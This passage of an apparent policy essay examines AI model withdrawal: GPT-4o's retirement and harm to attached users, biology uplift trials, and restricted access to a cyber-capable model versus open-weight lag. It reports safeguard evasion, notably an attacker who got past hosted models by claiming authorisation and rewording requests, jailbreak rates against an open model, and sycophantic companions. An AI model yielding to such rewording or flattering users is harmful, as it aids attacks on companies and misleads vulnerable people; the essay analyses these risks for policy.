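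This comparison used the October version of GPT-5, not the August version that replaced GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated tests, the August version gave acceptable answers in 27% of difficult conversations about mental health and 50% of those about emotional reliance. The October version scored 92% and 97%. OpenAI gave no GPT-4o scores for these tests, but it had earlier reported that the August version improved on GPT-4o by more than 25% in mental health emergencies. By OpenAI's figures, a good part of the benefit came from improving GPT-5 two months after it replaced GPT-4o.

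OpenAI made the later replacements, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, warmer in response to people who missed GPT-4o, and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Those changes may be harmless, but the October scores don't cover them.

### What the loss did to attached users

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyses posts from the #Keep4o protest movement and quotes one user who credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. Another user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

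Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a small OpenAI model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Posting peaked around the time GPT-4o was retired in February. The posts are good evidence of what the protesters felt and why, but because they come only from people who chose to protest, they can't show how many other users were hurt or whether anyone's health got worse. The protesters also judged for themselves whether the model was good for them, as the users who liked the April update had done.

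The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 occasions on which a company changed or ended an AI companion, GPT-4o's removal among them, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 of these. Automated classifiers marked posts that expressed anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and so on. The researchers then compared the 14 days after each change with the 90 days before it, using three unrelated Reddit communities to allow for outside events. For most of the outcomes, their model amounts to this:

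log-odds of a marked post = usual level + earlier trend + outside changes + *θ* + *ψ* × days since the change

The last two terms apply only after the change. *θ* is the immediate jump, and *ψ* is the rate at which it then grows or fades. For suicidal expression, *θ* was 0.109, so the odds rose by 11.5% (*e*^0.109 ≈ 1.115). If 2% of posts had been marked before, about 2.2% would be marked afterwards. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress. For stress, *ψ* was −0.0038 a day, so the jump would disappear after about 15 days if it kept fading at that rate.

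Users reacted worse when a disruption removed something the relationship depended on. The researchers put GPT-4o's removal in this group of disruptions, after which the change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% higher than after milder ones. Users' loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model.

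These results suggest that the distress went beyond a few loud complaints, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The estimates pool 19 events, with no separate figure for GPT-4o, and the range for the average rise in suicidal expression includes zero. The study also measures the language community members use, which may not reflect their health. When a companion disappears, people who had been fine may describe the loss in terms of death and grief, and people who were already distressed may post more. The researchers also selected many of the events partly because users had reacted badly to them.

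### Evidence about longer absences

No experiment has tracked what happened to GPT-4o's attached users after they stopped using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closest. It recruited 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 and randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for a short period. It reports that those who stopped became less lonely and interacted more with other people.

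Random assignment makes this study far better evidence of cause and effect than posts on Reddit. But the participants had volunteered for a two-week break and knew it would end, so they were in a different position from someone who thinks a company has killed their partner. OpenAI had also already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so none of them was losing it there.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. Loneliness could also explain the link, since lonely people may rely on chatbots more and feel worse for other reasons.

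The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Losing a companion suddenly may hurt for days or weeks, while spending less time with one may help over months. If *H* is the harm the old model does each month, *T* the number of months it would otherwise have stayed, and *L* the harm of the loss itself, withdrawal comes out ahead when

(1 − *q*) × *H* × *T* > *L*

The left side grows every month, while *L* mostly comes at once and may fade. That favours withdrawal over a long enough period, with one serious exception, since a suicide in the first week is permanent. Nobody has measured *H* or *L* for GPT-4o.

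### Rebuilding the same persona elsewhere

Attached users who rebuild their companion on another service may suffer the loss and still face the risk. A companion in ChatGPT consists of a model and text, including instructions about how to behave, saved memories and earlier conversations. OpenAI controls the model, but users can copy the text. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people preserved companions as character descriptions, exported chats and personality prompts. Users can paste this material into another chatbot to get the new model to imitate the companion.

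Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved their AI companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, and one had moved theirs to a model running on their own computer. The person who went to Grok found the companion much the same, though "a little less poetic". The study came out in January, before GPT-4o's final retirement, so they were reacting to OpenAI's earlier changes and its general attitude to companions.

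Others found the copy a poor replacement. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, could recreate a character on another service but thought it "would not feel like the same companion". Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Few people may have moved, or those who did may have stopped posting under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o.

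For a user who rebuilds a companion, *q* depends on where they move it. If they run a model at home, no company watches for signs of crisis and no system passes a suicidal conversation to a safer model, so the risk could well rise. Moving to a mainstream rival might raise or lower the risk. The copied text may matter as much as the new model, since a long record of a chatbot agreeing with everything can lead the new model to do the same. Nobody has published a comparison of how rebuilt companions behave, or a count of them.

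The two withdrawals should therefore be judged differently. In August 2025 OpenAI changed the model for everyone who used the default, and very few of those people had a companion to rebuild. The case for that change is strong, though it would have been stronger if the October version of GPT-5 had been ready and OpenAI had given users some warning. By February 2026 the remaining users were a small group, probably including many of the most attached. They had the most to gain from leaving GPT-4o, but were also the most likely to be hurt by losing it or to take their companion elsewhere. OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice, after which their old conversations opened in a newer model.

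## What users keep after access ends: a classroom experiment and biology trials

People who lost GPT-4o could keep their old conversations and paste them into another chatbot. Someone who has asked a model for help with a weapon can keep the answers in the same way. One objection to withdrawing any model is therefore that it comes too late, because users have already learned what they could from it. Whether the objection holds depends on what they kept. A person can save an answer without understanding it, and even someone who understands it may be unable to solve the next problem alone.

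### Saved text, understood facts and unaided ability

Suppose a woman repairs an old car with a chatbot's help and then loses access to it. She may have kept three things:

- Saved text, such as the chatbot's instructions for replacing the brake pads. She can follow them again next year, but they cover only the questions she thought to ask.
- Understood facts, such as why worn pads squeal. She can use these without looking anything up, until she forgets them.
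- The ability to solve new problems without help, such as working out why the engine has started to stall.

Withdrawal takes none of these away, but it does end the chatbot's help with the stalling engine. If she never learned to diagnose a fault herself, she can't work out why the engine stalls.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that can cause harm or help someone cause it. Nobody can undo such a disclosure. People can copy a saved answer as easily as a file of model weights, and they can pass on a remembered fact without a file. The inability to undo a disclosure matters most when one piece of information is enough to do harm, such as a password or a software flaw that a model found before access ended, and less in a long project where new problems keep coming up.

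One way to measure what former users keep is to compare three groups on the same test. Let *C* be the average score of people who still have the model, *A* the score of people whose access has ended, and *N* the score of people who never had it. Then

retained share = (*A* − *N*) / (*C* − *N*)

A retained share of 1 means that withdrawal changes nothing for former users, and 0 means that they do no better than people who never had the model. The share is negative if they do worse. Even at 1, withdrawal would keep the model's help from anyone who had not yet asked for it.

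### Students who practised with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what students at a large Turkish high school could do once they no longer had a chatbot. The experiment took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. The study first circulated as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and *PNAS* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

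Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. A teacher first went over a topic the students had already covered. The students then practised on a set of problems, and finally took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

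1. Textbooks and notes only.
2. A plain chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and much like ChatGPT.
3. A tutoring version of the same chatbot. Its hidden instructions contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

The table adds the researchers' estimated effects to the average scores of the students without a chatbot.

| Group | Practice score | Difference from no chatbot | Exam score, no help | Difference from no chatbot |
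|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28% | | 32% | |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 48% higher | 27% | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 65% | 127% higher | 32% | About the same |

The 17% drop is statistically significant but imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 30%. Treating practice and exam scores as comparable gives a retained share of about −0.4 for the plain chatbot and close to zero for the tutoring version. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better than their classmates in the exam.

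Bastani and colleagues favour the explanation for the drop that students copied answers and missed the practice. The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" Students are better at catching arithmetic errors than flaws in reasoning, yet both kinds of chatbot error lowered practice scores by a similar amount, as one would expect if they weren't checking the answers. The researchers also considered whether the plain chatbot had taught students wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when they asked it for solutions. In that case, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the chatbot's logical errors, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

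The tutoring version would not answer that question. Students sent it more messages and increasingly tried the problems themselves, which probably explains why they avoided the drop. They also believed it had improved their exam results, but it had not. The plain chatbot's users did not notice that they had learned less. A former user's confidence is therefore poor evidence of what they can still do.

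The exam came minutes after the practice, so the lower scores show how much less students had learned in that session, not that the chatbot made them forget mathematics. The experiment suggests that people who use a model to get answers may lose nearly all of its help when access ends. But the students also took the exam without their notes. A real user can keep every conversation, and the experiment didn't measure how much that would have helped.

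### What adults keep when they want to learn

Schoolchildren reviewing algebra may be a poor guide to adults who badly want to know something. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a better result among 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, and were paid according to how well they did. The researchers allowed any AI tool in half of the rooms and banned AI in the others. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

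Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about 76% of the gain had lasted. Only 68% of them had used AI, so the benefit to users was probably larger. Because students took both tests without AI, the 76% measures how much of their learning lasted the week. It is not a retained share as defined above, because it leaves out what the AI could have done for them if they still had it.

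How people used the tool mattered here too. About half of the AI users mainly asked for explanations, and their test gains persisted. About a third had the AI draft their essay, and the improvement in their essays disappeared when they had to write without it. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated or more capable.

Other studies of adults are less encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and then did substantially worse on a test without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects.

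Someone planning harm might be motivated to study for months and ask the model to explain every step. But they could also just copy its answers, because they want a result and copying is the quickest way to get one. They would have most reason to learn, or at least to save everything, if they expected to lose access. A developer that announces a withdrawal weeks ahead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, gives them time to do so.

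### A written plan is easy to keep

Biology is the field where people worry most about what a model might teach. In several controlled trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic hired 8 to 10 people per group through two contracting firms, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

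In Anthropic's account, reproduced by AI for Less Suffering, people with access to the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made "substantially fewer critical failures" than the internet group. The advantage was largest with Claude Opus 4, the strongest of those models. The groups were so small that one or two unusually able people could have shifted the average a long way. The trials still contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

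Participants wrote their plans with Claude's help and saved them as text, so ending access the next morning would not have made the plans worse. The objection that withdrawal comes too late is strongest for people who have already finished a good plan. It is weaker once they try to carry the plan out, because the trial did not test whether they could revise it when something went wrong.

### Biology problems on a computer

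In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. After statistical adjustment, access to several leading models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high with access.

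The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the AI alone scored 49%. This suggests that much of the models' ability did not pass to the users. The novices' answers were also longer and more like AI writing, and the researchers believe that many contained text copied directly from a model.

Ten of the participants alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it for two months. They answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, including a practical virology test on which they averaged 28% with AI and 5% without. They must have worked through other biology problems with AI before doing many of their tasks without it, yet they still got very few right. This is only weak evidence that little general ability carried over, because everyone who answered these questions also used AI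 on some of them, and people who never used it might have scored even lower than 5%.

Another part of the study shows how useful a saved document can be. For one long virology exercise, the researchers gave all the human participants the published paper describing the underlying method. The group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed most of the need for AI. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

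Safeguards would not have stopped most of these people from saving answers before a withdrawal, since nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues, citing Bostrom, acknowledge that their paper carries an "attention hazard", the risk of drawing attention to a possibility even when the facts are already available. They judge that hiding the result would do more harm because it would leave governments and developers unprepared.

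### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

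Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. AI seemed to help with one of these tasks, growing cells, which 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group completed. That difference was not quite statistically significant, though it was among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and got further through almost every stage of the work.

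The trial does not rule out that AI helps in a laboratory. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

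Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they were using the models for continuing help rather than a single set of instructions. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and it would still be available if a chatbot were withdrawn.

Unworkable choices of materials and method may explain part of the result, which many people read as proof that laboratory work depends on a feel for the job that no text can convey. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations, concentrating on this choice, which required only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination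 and method that could have worked. Twelve of the 77 people in the group finished the task. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% implied by the earlier count (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes.

This affects how much useful advice users keep after a withdrawal. Someone who saved a chatbot's advice in mid-2025 may have saved its errors too, and a novice often can't tell which parts are wrong. Advice saved from a 2026 model is more likely to work. The later a developer withdraws a capable model, the stronger the objection that users have already taken what they need.

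Retained facts may also make a weaker substitute more dangerous. A user who has learned enough to notice a bad answer can reject it and ask again, and so could get more out of a weaker open-weight model than a beginner would. In the earlier formula, *q* would be higher for former users than for new ones.

Manual skill is harder to assess. Someone who has spent weeks learning to keep cells alive will probably retain that skill after losing access to the model. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and they warn against relying on inexperience for protection. If they are right, withdrawing a model after users have finished training would reduce risk less than the low completion rates in Active Site's trial suggest.

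### No biology trial measured what people kept

| Trial | Participants | Result with AI, compared with internet only | Test after losing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8–10 per group | Much better written plans | None; participants wrote the graded plans with access |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | About 17% correct, against 5% | Ten people alternated, but nobody did the same tasks without ever using AI |
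| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% | None; access lasted until the final day |

All three trials estimate *C* − *N*, the advantage of having the model over never having had it. None of them measures *A*, the performance of people who had the model and then lost it, so nobody can calculate a retained share for biology. The classroom experiment suggests that share could be very low for unaided problem-solving, and Contractor and Reyes show that people can retain facts for at least a week. Neither result shows how well a trained novice with saved conversations would perform after losing access to the model.

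A trial could measure what users keep by ending access for part of the AI group before the last few weeks and setting everyone new tasks. If only some of those people kept their saved conversations, comparing them with the others would show how much the conversations helped. Comparing the people without saved conversations to the internet-only group would show what they had learned from the AI. Active Site's trial was too small for this, since dividing its AI group three ways would have left about 26 people in each part, of whom one or two might have completed the core tasks.

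## Claude Mythos Preview: how much time restricted access buys

The longer people can use a model, the more answers and skills they keep when access ends. A developer can avoid this by never offering the model to the public. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, announcing on 7 April 2026 that it would give the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

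Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public rather than withdrawing it after release. Members of the public therefore lost nothing, and they had no downloaded copies or saved conversations to fall back on. Withholding a model is like withdrawing it on the day of release, so this case shows the most that a very early withdrawal could gain. The gain is time before other developers offer the same abilities.

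### What Anthropic restricted

To break into a computer, an attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in its software) and an exploit (a working way to use that flaw). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, the system that runs most servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

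Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level before long, so it set up Project Glasswing to let defenders find and repair flaws first. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations joined later.

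Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The trend is a straight line through scores since early 2025 on an index that combines about fifteen tests, most of which test the ability to build exploits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. These figures compare each model with the expected progress of leading models, so they do not show how long an open-weight model would take to catch up.

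### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

Restricting Mythos Preview would have gained little if other models could already do the same work. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. The developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in their code and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did this better than earlier tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to check.

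Epoch AI says the critics are partly right about finding flaws but not about exploiting them. Earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, and a working exploit also proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people time checking. AISLE's result is also weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw somebody has already found is easier than finding one in a large program nobody has searched.

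So the restriction mainly kept the public from using the model to write exploits. Anyone could still look for flaws with an older or cheaper model, and a skilled attacker could then write the exploit by hand.

### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the time well. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

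Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the recent increase in vulnerability discoveries. Anthropic earlier reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Epoch AI also found that published records of serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It cautions that a sharp rise in spending on searches may explain much of this increase.

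Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, fixed far less. By 22 May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had fixed 97 (6%). A low figure was to be expected that early, since many of the reports were recent, but the later numbers are worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by early November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

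The ledger understates what Glasswing achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. It omits fixes that Microsoft or Cisco makes to its own products. The ledger may also miss some open-source fixes. Developers usually publish an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities once they have a fix, and VulnCheck found 442 entries there crediting Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

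Even so, Anthropic wrote in May that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI had found. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports down to give them more time to design fixes, according to an article on longform.social. Reports also vary in quality. VulnCheck notes that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which thousands of raw AI findings shrank to 99 checked reports for six projects. An extra month of exclusive access helps little if a project has nobody free to write the fixes.

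### How long others took to catch up

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai considered the model so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It released the weights in late August, just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

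*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the moment when comparable models arrived. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 highly, calling it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

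Other researchers have measured the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a leading closed one, across more than one pair of models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The testers also ran models on simulated computer networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These networks had no active defenders, and AISI regards the result as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than short tasks. CAISI separately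 found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open-weight and closed models using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index of general ability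 for the first months of 2026.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Combined hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |

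The general figures are a poor guide to hacking ability, since a model can match a rival's overall score and still be worse at building exploits. Raschka's method also counts only closed models that the public can use, so it leaves out withheld models such as Mythos Preview. As he acknowledges, his figures therefore understate how far ahead the leading developers are in private.

The sources also don't quite agree on whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before late August is early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By that count, GLM-5.3 still fell short, and the full lead lasted longer than five months. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if it doesn't equal Mythos Preview.

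Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability seems to be shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. A substitute that arrives later can also be cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

### The arithmetic of delay

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders. A withdrawal can preserve only the part of it that remains. If an open-weight equivalent arrives *L* months after a model's release, and the developer withdraws the model after *t* months, then

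time gained ≤ *L* − *t*

and nothing is gained once *t* reaches *L*. The table gives the most that a withdrawal could gain, in months, for three of the lags above.

| Withdrawal | *L* = 3 | *L* = 4 | *L* = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release (withholding) | 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| After 1 month | 2 | 3 | 5.5 |
| After 3 months | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| After 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a lag of 6.5 months, a developer who acts after one month gains 5.5 months, while one who acts after six gains only half a month. A developer who spends months deciding whether a model is too dangerous may therefore lose most of the benefit of withdrawing it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from the start (*t* = 0), and gained nearly five months if GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent.

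The calculation assumes that withdrawal doesn't change when substitutes arrive. Withdrawal might delay them if a rival had been distilling the model and lost access to its outputs. It might also bring them forward, because a developer that announces a model it considers too dangerous to release tells its rivals what is possible. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for the skill Anthropic had publicised, but there is no evidence that it did so because of the publicity.

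For some attackers, even *L* − *t* overstates the time that restricted access buys, because a hosted rival may meet their needs before any open-weight model does. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two older hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was authorised to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged only ten violations between them, and each time he got around the problem by rewording his request. He carelessly edited his CV on the computer he was attacking from, so this route evidently required little skill.

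The restrictions had less left to protect by October 6, when Anthropic opened its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work, to qualifying professionals through three levels of access.

### Whether delay prevents attacks or postpones them

A delay prevents harm if defenders repair a flaw before attackers can use it. If the flaw is still there when the substitute arrives, the attack may happen later. If defenders repair a share *f* of the dangerous flaws during the delay, the delay prevents roughly that share of the harm and postpones the remaining 1 − *f*.

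The May figures show that open-source projects had repaired 6% of the reported flaws in about six weeks. As a crude estimate, they would repair about a fifth in five months at that pace, leaving four-fifths for anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 to exploit. The true share repaired could be higher, since many of those reports had only just arrived, or much lower, if the ledger's later count is nearly complete. Mozilla presumably repaired a far larger share, so the five months helped Firefox users much more than people who rely on a program maintained by one volunteer.

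Delay has some value too. Uren gives examples of criminal malware services that returned within three to six months of a police takedown. The criminals still had to spend time and effort rebuilding, and the police sometimes took the services down again. That option is missing here, because nobody can take down an open-weight model once it is released.

Security fixes can also help attackers. When an open-source developer publishes one, anyone can read the changed code and work out what was wrong, often before users have received the update. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. By autumn an open-weight model could do similar work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new Firefox version came out. It produced a web page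 that could read files from a visitor's computer, and succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 setting up and testing the method. They spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome without producing a successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

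Mozilla, the best-performing defender in Glasswing, repaired hundreds of flaws, but this did not make Firefox safe from a free model six months later. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest successful attempt took 12 hours. To keep the benefit of a delay, developers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

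### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The rise began just after GLM-5.3's weights were released, as one would expect if withholding Mythos Preview had only postponed the harm.

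The details fit that explanation less well. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That suggests most of the attackers did not need anything like Mythos Preview. In September, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws, and guessed that criminals were doing well enough with years-old ones (*There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, 2026). People had also started using open models before GLM-5.3 existed. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak.

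Withholding the strongest model could do little about attacks of this kind. It mattered more for unknown flaws that only a very capable attacker could exploit, but the evidence on those is harder to interpret. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) defends Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. He expected incidents to accelerate, but he did not expect a sudden change in the level of risk. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which some called "Black October", left him nervous about the claim and unsure that "fine" was the right word.

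Lambert's comparison also leaves out the software repairs made before GLM-5.3's release. Mozilla, Microsoft and others had spent nearly five months on them, using better tools than the public had. If Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April, attackers could have used it on the same software without those repairs. If the weeks after GLM-5.3's release were calm, the delay may be part of the reason.

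## Claude Fable 5: a suspension while rival models could do the same

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but two months later, on 9 June 2026, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. The new model had safeguards meant to stop people using it for attacks. On 12 June a US government order led Anthropic to shut it down for all users. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 stayed available, and Anthropic later found that both could do what had prompted the order. How much the shutdown reduced risk depends on how much weight one gives to the availability of these rivals, and developers, researchers and officials disagree about that.

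### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

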